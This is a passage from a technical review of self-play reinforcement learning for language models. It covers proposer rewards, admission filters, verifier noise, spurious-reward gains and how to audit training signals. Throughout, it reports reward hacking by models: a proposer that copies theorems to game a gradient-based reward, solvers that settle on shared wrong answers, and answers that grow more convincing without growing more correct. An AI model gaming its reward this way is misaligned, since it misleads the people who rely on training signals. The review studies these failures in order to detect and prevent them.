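The guide depends on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, looked for flaws, and set the guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws. The guide may therefore miss flaws that did not appear in that run. They expect that a guide that never learns will not be enough for the hardest problems.

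The solver can also disrupt the proposer's reward. With a different training algorithm, the solver's attempts became so alike that it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then received no reward for nearly all of its theorems and stopped learning. Training on majority votes also makes a solver's answers more alike, so it could weaken the proposer's reward in the same way.

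### Rewarding the effect on the solver

A proposer should aim for tasks that improve the solver, and difficulty is only a proxy for that. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to estimate the improvement directly. It computes the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task, which gives the direction training would move the solver's weights, and compares it with the gradient on a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, so it is close to 1 when a small training step on the task would also help with the reference problems and negative when the step would hurt.

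The table compares this reward with Absolute Zero's on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. All three versions learned from coding tasks with computed answers. The scores are average percentages on three coding and five maths benchmarks.

| Proposer reward | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the solver's results count | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's proposer reward added about two points in coding but nothing in maths, although the version without it was run only once and the others three times. CompassPlay improved both scores, but it needs more computation. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths. It also reintroduces human labels, since its reference set consists of 32 maths problems with known solutions.

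The proposer could exploit the new reward too. In a Lean experiment, the system gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, asked for a new one, and used the original theorem's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match that proof's gradient was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many of them the same theorem with different names. With a difficulty reward, the share fell below 1%.

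Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differs from the original almost eliminated the copying. After 150 iterations, this version had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, in one run each. It reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Rewarding different wording alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so novelty helped only when combined with a measure of what the solver would learn.

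### The learnable-information argument

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for these failures. It argues that self-play keeps improving a model only if each round's tasks contain more for the model to learn than the previous round's.

They define this with a principle from information theory called minimum description length. The best description of a dataset is the one that minimises:

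length of a model of the data + length of whatever the model fails to predict

Data contains learnable information, called epiplexity, and noise. A long row of zeros has little of either. Random coin flips are almost all noise, because no model can predict them better than chance. Worked arithmetic problems contain structure that a learner can reuse. The split depends on the learner, since data that looks random to a small model may have a pattern that a larger one can find.

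A model can learn from self-play even if its weights already contain everything it will write, because some problems are easier to create than to solve. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore multiply two primes and give the solver the product to factor, which the solver cannot yet do. This adds no new information to the system, but it may make learnable what was previously out of the solver's reach. If the problem is too hard, however, the solver will be unable to distinguish the answer from noise, and training will stall.

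Difficulty is also a poor reward for the same reason. A solver can have a 25% pass rate on the program that returns one of four letters because the output looks random to it, and the same pass rate on a good maths problem because the problem has structure it has yet to learn.

From this, Liu and colleagues derive three requirements for lasting progress:

- The proposer and the checker must improve along with the solver.
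- The model's size or its thinking time must grow.
- The system must keep seeking information from outside.

One way to estimate the learnable information in a set of tasks is to train a model on the set and record its loss on each token the first time that token appears. Subtracting the fully trained model's loss on the same tokens and summing the differences gives the estimate. A large total means there was a lot to learn and the model learned it.

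They tested this in two small experiments with Absolute Zero's three types of task. In the first, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more of it than the other two types. Larger solvers could extract more of this information up to a certain size, beyond which they extracted less, possibly because the largest models memorised the tasks. In the second experiment, the learnable information fluctuated sharply during self-play instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive.

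These results fit the argument but do not establish the "only" in the paper's title. That would require evidence that self-play stalls whenever learnable information stops rising, and the second experiment covers just one kind of system. Other work counts against the stricter requirements. Self-Guided Self-Play was still proving new target theorems after 200 rounds with a fixed-size model and a guide that never learned, although the targets came from outside the system. R-Diverse improved for five rounds without enlarging its model or using documents.

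Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that learnable information may be useless for the tasks that matter. Errors can also be learnable. Suppose a question is about the sum of the squared digits of a number, but the answer key always gives the square of the digit sum. The solver can learn the wrong rule as easily as the correct one, and this would count as a gain under the measure.

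## Filtering which generated tasks enter training

Changing the proposer's reward is one way to get better tasks. Another is to discard bad tasks with an admission filter before the solver trains on them. Absolute Zero uses the Python interpreter both to filter tasks and to check answers, so we can't tell from its results whether the filtering or the checking keeps training stable.

Pu and colleagues separated them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs that it had written itself, and they varied three things:

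- **The solver's reward.** A grounded solver earns 1 if its answer matches the interpreter's output. An ungrounded solver earns the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer, so an answer that 12 rollouts share earns 0.75.
- **The proposer's reward.** Both versions earn 1 minus the pass rate. For a grounded proposer, the answer key is the interpreter's output. For an ungrounded one, it is the output that the proposer predicted when it wrote the program.
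- **The filter.** When it is on, a program must run and give the same output twice. When it is off, any response in a readable format gets in.

They also repeated the experiment in a much simpler language they had invented, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For given values of the variables, a valid expression always produces the same whole number. For example, ADD(MUL(x, x), y) gives 13 when x = 3 and y = 4.

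### Results with and without the filter

Training lasted up to 700 steps, and the solver received 8 tasks per step. The table shows the percentage accuracy on new output-prediction problems for the seven combinations that Pu and colleagues tried.

| Proposer | Solver | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71 | 61 |
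| Grounded | Ungrounded | On | 67 | 63 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | On | 67 | 60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the filter and collapsed in every run without it. With the filter on, replacing the interpreter's answers with agreement among rollouts lowered scores by only about 4 points. The filter made the same difference on tests where the model had to predict a program's input or write code.

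Without the filter, ungrounded solvers in the Python runs settled on shared answers that were wrong. Within about 200 steps, their average reward was almost 100 percentage points above their accuracy, which means that nearly all the rollouts agreed and almost none were right. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on false answers, corrupted tasks received higher rewards than clean ones, so low rewards did not limit the influence of bad tasks.

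Grounded solvers failed because programs with unpredictable outputs filled the pool and made the answer key unreliable. This explains why the solvers stopped learning, but not why they fell from 14% to below 1%, since an uninformative reward should leave a solver roughly where it started. Training may have reinforced behavior that worked on the unpredictable programs but hurt the solvers on normal ones, though the experiment does not identify that behavior.

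### Why grounded solvers survived in the simple language

In the simple language, a grounded solver's answers are graded correctly on every valid expression, with or without a filter. An expression that divides by zero has no output to match, so if all 16 rollouts get zero reward, the solver learns nothing from them under GRPO. In that case, bad tasks waste training time but don't teach the solver anything false.

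An ungrounded solver lacks this protection because its reward never depends on the interpreter. Its rollouts can all give the same wrong number, or the same answer to an expression that has no valid answer. This is why only the ungrounded solvers fell well below their starting accuracy.

The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The drops to 38% and 18% are too large to be chance, but the scores of 50% and 58% are within that margin of the starting 53%. The gains with the filter, to between 60% and 63%, are close to the margin.

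The filter in this language admits an expression only if it works for all 25 combinations of integer x and y between −2 and 2. It rejects DIV(x, y) because y is zero in five of those combinations. The filter had no ambiguous outputs to remove, so its benefit must have come from excluding expressions that fail on some inputs. Tasks without an answer therefore seem enough to make an ungrounded solver collapse.

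### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In the unfiltered Python runs, an ungrounded solver collapsed in fewer steps when its proposer was grounded, meaning it had access to real outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to grounded proposers writing clean, well-structured programs, which are the easiest for rollouts to agree on, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

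The reward formula may also have contributed to the collapse. Suppose the interpreter prints 44 for the digit problem but most rollouts answer 100. The grounded proposer earns a high reward because the solver is usually wrong, and the ungrounded solver's training makes 100 even more common. The proposer learns to propose programs that most rollouts get wrong, and the solver learns to give those wrong answers more often. The same incentive exists when the filter is on, and those runs did not collapse, so this incentive could only have sped up a collapse that had another cause.

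The only evidence for the paradox is how fast the runs collapsed in Python, where both ended below 1%. In the simple language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other run.

### Letting some failed programs through

With both roles ungrounded, Pu and colleagues then changed the filter to admit a fixed share of the programs that had failed the check. It still admitted every valid program.

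With no leak, the solver's average reward was 16 points above its accuracy on the training tasks. A 5% leak widened this gap to 44 points but lowered accuracy on new problems only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy on new problems was 65.1% with a 20% leak and fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak.

The average over a broader set of tests, covering several kinds of problem, did not show this collapse. With the 40% leak, it was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%. It fell below that level only with a 70% leak, and only by about one point.

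The early jump in the gap may have come from adding failed programs to the training set rather than from the solver getting worse. A failed program has no correct output, so the solver's accuracy on it is always zero, but the solver's rollouts can still earn a reward by agreeing with each other.

A small leak rate can also add many broken tasks, because the rate is a share of the failed programs, not of the pool. The table shows what share of newly admitted tasks would be broken if the proposer wrote 1,000 programs.

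| Programs that fail the check | 5% leak | 40% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 5% | 29% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 31% | 78% |

The timing of leaks might also matter, since early mistakes could misdirect later training. Pu and colleagues tested this by training with a strict filter for 150 steps and then introducing a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but fell to 42.0% at step 450, compared with 67.4% for the strict run, and was 48.1% at step 500, compared with 68.6%. This seems inconsistent with the main experiment, where the same leak from the first step did almost no harm. Late leaks may be more damaging, or results may vary a lot between runs, but in either case a 5% leak is not clearly safe.

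### When almost nothing gets in

A strict filter kept training stable but did not keep the solver improving. In the fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. In the ungrounded run with no leak, fewer than 1% of proposals were still entering the pool late in training.

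Loosening the filter did not help, because the share of proposals that entered the pool stayed flat for leaks of up to 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the main limit was a separate requirement that tasks match the solver's current ability. They suggest keeping the validity check strict and either adding outside tasks occasionally or planning the order of difficulty.

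Other filters admit more as training goes on. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to long, multi-step tasks, the acceptance rate rose from about 45% to about 80%. Its filter requires a final task description and a list of subtasks without repeats, and any application or object in the description must appear in the record of the proposer's actions. A proposer can learn to meet fixed rules like these, but the right difficulty keeps changing as the solver improves, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the tasks are useful.

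### The filter is also a source of outside information

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability under every reward they tested, even one that has no access to the correct answers. The system as a whole did have access to them, however, because the filter ran every program. The solver never saw the programs' outputs, but the filter ensured that every task it kept had a definite answer.

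The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can use its own judgment to filter the tasks it generates. R-Zero's filter, for example, relies only on agreement among the solver's answers and can admit impossible questions. The result also saves little work in Python, because a system that has run a program already has the correct output. It would be more useful for tasks where a program can confirm that an answer exists but can't easily find it.

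A strict filter also needs an accurate check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based checker accepted were correct. Using the checker's verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them as a hard filter made results worse.

The other half of the conclusion, that no reward is enough without a filter, holds only for Python. In the simple language, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the language, which they say acts as a filter because its outputs are never ambiguous.

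A check can have much the same effect on the solver whether it is used as a filter or as part of the reward. If a reward rule gave zero to every answer whenever a program failed the two-run check, GRPO would make no update from that task, much as if the task had been removed. However, the task would still take up a place in the batch, and the proposer might still earn a reward for writing it.

### Why voting can still collapse on clean problems

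He and colleagues ran their voting experiments on human-written maths problems with known answers, so nearly all of the problems should pass a check for a definite answer. Training on votes still collapsed eventually, so removing unanswerable tasks can't always prevent collapse.

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the filter prevents a fast collapse but not this slower one, which Pu and colleagues stopped too early to see. Their 700 steps of 8 tasks covered at most 5,600 tasks, counting repeats, while the longest run by He and colleagues covered roughly 68,000. When He and colleagues used 16 rollouts per problem, as Pu and colleagues did, their model collapsed within 220 steps, or about 14,000 problems. The unfiltered Python runs reached their false consensus after only about 200 steps of 8 tasks, or 1,600 tasks.

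The filtered runs look more stable when counted in steps instead of problems, since 700 is well above 220, but the number of different tasks may explain the difference. Pu and colleagues generated up to 128 proposals per step, so an admission rate of 0.7% adds at most about one new task per step. The solver must have spent much of its late training on tasks it had already seen, and He and colleagues found that voting stayed stable on small sets repeated many times. The shortage of new tasks that stopped the solver from improving may also have kept it from collapsing.

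The tasks also differed. Tracing a short program is mechanical, and the ungrounded solver's 67% accuracy suggests that its most common answer was usually right. On competition maths, the most common answer is wrong more often. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that voting remained stable on the easiest third of the same maths set.

The form of the reward is a less likely explanation. An agreement share gives minority answers some reward and a majority vote gives them none, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If 10 of 16 rollouts give one answer and 6 give another, the advantages are about +0.77 and −1.29 under either rule. The advantages differ only when the rollouts give three or more distinct answers.

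Running the filtered, ungrounded system with 64 tasks a step and a steady supply of new ones would help to separate these explanations.

### How much noise training on fixed tasks can tolerate

Rad and colleagues measured how many wrong verdicts training can withstand when the tasks don't change. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 12.8% of the Python problems before training. The first column is Youden's index, which must be above zero for the solver to improve, according to their theory.

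| Index | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At the same index, accepting wrong answers did slightly more damage than rejecting correct ones. The theory also predicts that every run with a positive index will eventually reach the same accuracy, but the noisy runs were still behind after 1,410 steps. Adding a KL penalty changes that prediction, because training then settles at a level that depends on the index.

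Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and added noise by sometimes reversing the verdicts for a whole group of rollouts. Pu and colleagues cite this work as showing that up to 15% noise does little harm. In the main results, the average test score was within one point of noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with an interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general threshold.

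Their noise was also unusually mild. Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage, so with a reversal rate of p the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20%, it keeps the correct direction and 60% of its size. The system draws new noise on each pass, so a problem with reversed verdicts on one pass will probably have correct ones on the next. Reversing individual rollouts was more harmful. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise.

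The solver did worse with a real judge, a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The solver's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

Labels that stay wrong harm training too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier evidence that training tolerates wrong labels came from supposedly wrong labels that were partly correct. After they rechecked the data, training on truly wrong labels gave maths results 8% to 10% worse than training on clean ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss in this work grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

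Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without reversed rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

### Why a self-play loop tolerates less

A filter with a 40% leak accepts all valid tasks and 40% of failed ones, so its index is 0.6. Pu and colleagues compare this with the threshold of zero and conclude that self-play needs a much higher index than training on fixed tasks does. But the index that Rad and colleagues use describes a checker that marks answers, while the 0.6 describes a filter that admits tasks. The leak experiment marked answers by agreement among rollouts, and the index of that signal can be below zero even when the filter's is high. The collapse at 40% therefore neither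 contradicts the threshold of zero nor establishes a new one.

There is still good reason to expect a self-play loop to tolerate less noise than a fixed dataset, because the loop's share of bad tasks can grow. Pu and colleagues argue that bad tasks in the pool lead the proposer to write more of them. A reward of 1 minus the pass rate would encourage this, because an unsolvable task earns the maximum. If the check wrongly admits a constant 5% of the programs it should reject, and those programs rise from 50% to 90% of the total, the share of broken tasks entering the pool becomes about six times as large.

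The errors also last longer, because a bad task stays in the pool and the solver may train on it several times. They are therefore more like the permanently wrong labels that Zhu and Kang studied than the constantly changing noise in the work of Plesner and colleagues.

The errors are also not random, because the same network writes the tasks and answers them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones on a fixed type of arithmetic problem. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer lowered the initial error rate but made the result worse, probably because it taught the model to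 consistently overshoot or undershoot.

Egashira and colleagues also found that the effect of a flaw depended on how often the model triggered it at the start. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear during training. With fixed tasks, only the solver's behaviour can make a trigger more common, but in self-play the proposer can too, by writing more tasks on which the checker fails.

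## The signals compared on the same models, and how to audit them

Liu and colleagues trained the same four base models with three of the four signals: a majority vote (R-Zero), executed code (Absolute Zero) and documents (SPICE, their own system). They ran every system themselves, and also tested a version of SPICE in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, writes the questions and stays fixed during training. The table gives average scores in per cent on seven maths and four general benchmarks.

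| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| SPICE, fixed larger proposer | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest on every model, 2.2 to 4.2 points ahead of the better of R-Zero and Absolute Zero. Those two were never more than 1.4 points apart, and their order reversed on the last model.

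The version of SPICE with a fixed proposer also took its answer keys from documents, yet it scored 1.9 to 4.2 points below the full system. Changing how the proposer works, with the same kind of key, therefore changed the average score by about as much as switching between signals did. This makes it hard to credit SPICE's lead to its answer keys.

In 19 of 44 cases, SPICE's score equals the best score in the other four rows to the decimal. Ties are common on small tests, but five of these are on AIME, where averaging each score over 32 runs should make exact ties less likely. The paper does not mention the ties, and SPICE's lead would be more convincing if another group reproduced it.

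### Why another paper reverses the order

Huang and colleagues compared their own system, R-Zero, with Absolute Zero on the same four base models, and R-Zero scored higher in maths on all four. On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero averaged 49.93 and Absolute Zero 46.42. SPICE, a paper from a rival group, reports 45.0 for R-Zero and 46.4 for Absolute Zero from its own runs of the same seven maths tests. The order reversed because R-Zero's average was nearly five points lower in SPICE's runs, while Absolute Zero's was almost identical in the two papers.

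Differences in scoring explain some of this. Huang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AMC problem, while Liu and colleagues counted a single attempt. R-Zero's AMC score was 57.3 in one paper and 45.0 in the other, and that difference accounts for more than a third of the gap in its average.

Even the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored differently on GSM8K in the two papers, with 87.8% in R-Zero's and 72.6% in SPICE's. All the trained versions in SPICE's table scored between 89% and 93%, so much of their apparent gain may come from learning to present answers in the format the scoring requires. GSM8K alone accounts for 1.6 of the 3.7 points R-Zero gained overall.

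The systems also differ in much more than the signal:

- **Tasks.** R-Zero's proposer writes maths problems and Absolute Zero's writes code, while half of SPICE's documents are mathematical and half general.
- **Proposer reward.** Each system uses its own formula.
- **Training length.** Liu and colleagues trained SPICE and Absolute Zero for 640 iterations. R-Zero got worse after five of its much longer rounds, so they reported its best result.
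- **Algorithm.** Each system uses a different update rule, and the solver trains on eight rollouts per question in SPICE, five in R-Zero and one in Absolute Zero.

Yu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on R-Zero, reran R-Zero and compared it with the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from SPICE's paper. They used nine of that paper's benchmarks, leaving out AIME. On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero averaged 48.2 in the new run, ahead of Absolute Zero at 46.9 but behind SPICE at 51.4. R-Zero's scores in SPICE's paper average 46.6 on the same nine benchmarks. More than half of that 1.6-point difference between the R-Zero averages comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, on which the new run got about 17 more right.

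On the Qwen3 models, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero only in the comparisons that some of R-Zero's own developers ran. The three comparisons include no system that learns from a reward model or a judge, and no model larger than 8 billion parameters. J-Zero, which uses a reward model, also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, but its starting score on checkable tasks was 44.9 instead of 35.8, so its results cannot be compared directly with the others.

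Experiments that change only the signal are more informative than comparisons between whole systems. In JURY-RL, confirming the majority answer with Lean raised the average by 1.0 to 2.8 points on the same questions, less than most of the differences between whole systems.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher benchmark score does not prove that a signal was correct, because some models improve under a reward that carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on existing maths problems, varying only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

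| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each rollout had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

With random rewards, upward and downward updates should cancel out over many rollouts. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's cap on the size of an update. The cap typically stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% would have to reach 102%, so the cap never limits its rise. The cap still limits that token's fall to 68%. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

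Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included such code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, but this increase can't fully explain the gain from random rewards. Even if every answer had used code and accuracy with code had stayed at 60.9%, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half of that gain.

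Memorization may explain some of the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, while random or incorrect rewards produced little or none.

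In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the trained model's internal workings. On MATH-500, training on wrong rewards made the model better at predicting memorised answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. By scaling certain neurons, they could strengthen or weaken its use of memorised answers. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked problems, the model improved only slightly, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They also found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B, which matters here because many self-play experiments use Qwen3 models.

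The cause is still in dispute. Gupta and Joshi describe a third explanation, that clipping is too weak to produce the gains and stronger models benefit because more of their randomly rewarded answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The checkpoint with more prior training gained more, so the quality of the rollouts cannot explain the difference.

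*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the effect is not strictly confined to Qwen. But on maths, Shao and colleagues found that these rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. TTRL also did little for most of the non-Qwen models they tried, although Lin and colleagues later reported gains on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

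### Controls for a fair comparison

These results call for several controls:

1. Repeat the training with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. The signal deserves credit only for the gain beyond these runs. In the table above, the majority vote beat random rewards by 5.7 points and true answers beat them by 7.7.
2. Include a model from another family.
3. Test on problems that people wrote, or a program generated, after the model's training data ended. On AIME 2025, whose questions were new to every model that Shao and colleagues used, the weak and uninformative rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true answers had a clear advantage.
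4. Score the starting model and every trained version with the same prompt and the same number of attempts, and repeat the training with different random seeds.
5. To compare signals, freeze one set of questions and change only the answer key.

The OctoThinker results show why the format control matters even outside the Qwen family. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It was probably failing to give a readable answer. R-Zero raised the score to 6.6%, Absolute Zero to 19.2% and SPICE to 26.8%, so only SPICE scored higher than guessing would. This test accounts for about four fifths of Absolute Zero's overall lead over R-Zero on that model.

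### Auditing a signal with trusted answers

Benchmarks measure the solver. To measure the signal itself, someone has to compare its verdicts with answers from a source that does not share its mistakes, as Zhou did with held-out GSM8K answers. For a self-play system, one audit could go like this:

1. At each checkpoint, draw 200 tasks at random from those that passed the admission filter.
2. Ask people to answer them without seeing the system's answer key, and let them mark a task as having no definite answer.
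3. Count how many keys match. This gives the label accuracy.
4. Take one rollout per task and note whether the signal accepted it and whether it was correct. This gives the solver's true accuracy and the signal's true-positive and false-positive rates.
5. Keep these tasks out of training.

For label accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of audited labels. With 140 of 200 labels correct, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or about 6 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 64% and 76%. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, use the same formula to choose a sample size. The formula gives 196 labels for a margin of 7 points when p is one half, the worst case.

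A change between two audits is less certain than either figure, because both contain sampling error. The margin for the difference is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n for the first audit plus the same quantity for the second. Applied to the 79%, 69% and 63% from R-Zero's GPT-4o audit, with 200 questions each time, it gives:

| Change in label accuracy | Fall, in points | Plausible range |
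|---|---|---|
| 79% to 63% | 16 | 7 to 25 |
| 79% to 69% | 10 | 1 to 19 |
| 69% to 63% | 6 | −3 to 15 |

The fall from 79% to 63% is clear, but the last step could be chance. At this level, a measured fall of 6 points is clear only with about 480 labels per audit. Each audit would need about 970 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of that size.

Taking more rollouts from the same tasks can't replace adding more tasks. If the eight rollouts on each task always agree, 200 rollouts from 25 tasks contain only 25 independent results. The margin of error at 70% is then 18 points, compared with 6 points for 200 independent results.

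Reusing the same questions helps when tracking the solver. Suppose the solver answers the same 200 questions at two checkpoints, and at the second it gets 20 wrong that it previously got right and 8 right that it previously got wrong. The net fall is again 6 points, but the margin of error is only about 5 points, because questions with unchanged results add no noise. This doesn't work for label accuracy in self-play, because the proposer writes new questions each time.

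The false-positive rate is harder to measure because only wrong answers count toward it. If the solver gets 120 of 200 tasks right and the signal accepts 32 of the 80 wrong answers, the rate is 40%, give or take 11 points. If the solver gets 180 right, only 20 wrong answers remain and the margin grows to about 21 points, so the auditor has to add tasks that the solver tends to fail. Even if the signal accepts none of 80 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could be nearly 4%, enough for a solver to find a flaw in the signal and learn to exploit it.

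Frequent audits also raise false alarms. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A sensible rule is to pause training after one bad result and act only if a fresh sample confirms it. If audit results are used to decide when to stop training, final accuracy should be measured on a separate set of questions, since the first set has influenced the choice of model.

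### What to log between audits

Yang and colleagues propose separate evaluations of what the model can do, how faithful the feedback is, and how good the tasks are. Telling these apart requires more than one curve, and two that diverge are often enough.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The reward rises but accuracy on trusted questions does not | The solver is exploiting the signal or agreeing on wrong answers |
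| The same final answer appears on many unrelated questions | Collapse has begun |
| The reward and the distance from the starting model jump together | Collapse is likely, so an earlier checkpoint is safer |
| The pass rate stays near one half while label accuracy falls | The proposer is writing questions with wrong or ambiguous keys |
| More tasks pass the filter but trusted accuracy stays flat | The tasks meet the filter's rules without teaching anything |
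| Few new tasks enter and old ones keep returning | The supply of useful tasks is running out |
| Most groups of rollouts all pass or all fail | The solver has little left to learn from these tasks |
| The training judge accepts more answers, but a judge that solves first does not | Answers are becoming more convincing without becoming more correct |
| Scores rise on old benchmarks but not on new problems | The model is recalling answers or has learned the format |

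Only the rows that mention trusted accuracy or label accuracy need human answers during training. The other rows use numbers that a training run already produces or that a program can calculate with little compute.

Yu and colleagues give an example of how relying on one measure can mislead. They tracked the diversity of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then rose again, which looks like a recovery. But question length rose sharply at the same time, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even if their content is no more varied. The questions also became harder for a fixed model, and they attribute much of this to length.

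### What a few human labels buy

Trusted answers can also go into training. Yu and colleagues' R-Few changes R-Zero by giving the proposer up to five human examples for each question it writes, and by training the solver on human examples alongside the generated ones. The table gives average scores on the nine benchmarks, with SPICE for comparison. General-Reasoner is a conventional system trained on the full human set.

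| System | Human examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 0 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The first 2,300 labelled examples raised the score about 1.5 points above R-Zero's, and the next 9,300 added about another point. SPICE, which uses documents instead of labelled questions, scored roughly as well. No run trained on either set of labelled examples alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from steadier self-play and how much from ordinary training on good questions.

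Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with training on a labelled maths set, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The maths average was 50.6 with the labelled set alone, 49.9 with R-Zero alone and 51.0 with the two mixed. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labels worked best, at 2.35 points above the labels alone. They suggest that mixing did less well because it dilutes the better data, but they did not establish this.

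Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, spend their labels on easy problems, which are cheaper to label. Their method, EasyRL, has no proposer and uses 20,000 existing maths problems:

1. The model trains on 2,000 easy problems with known answers.
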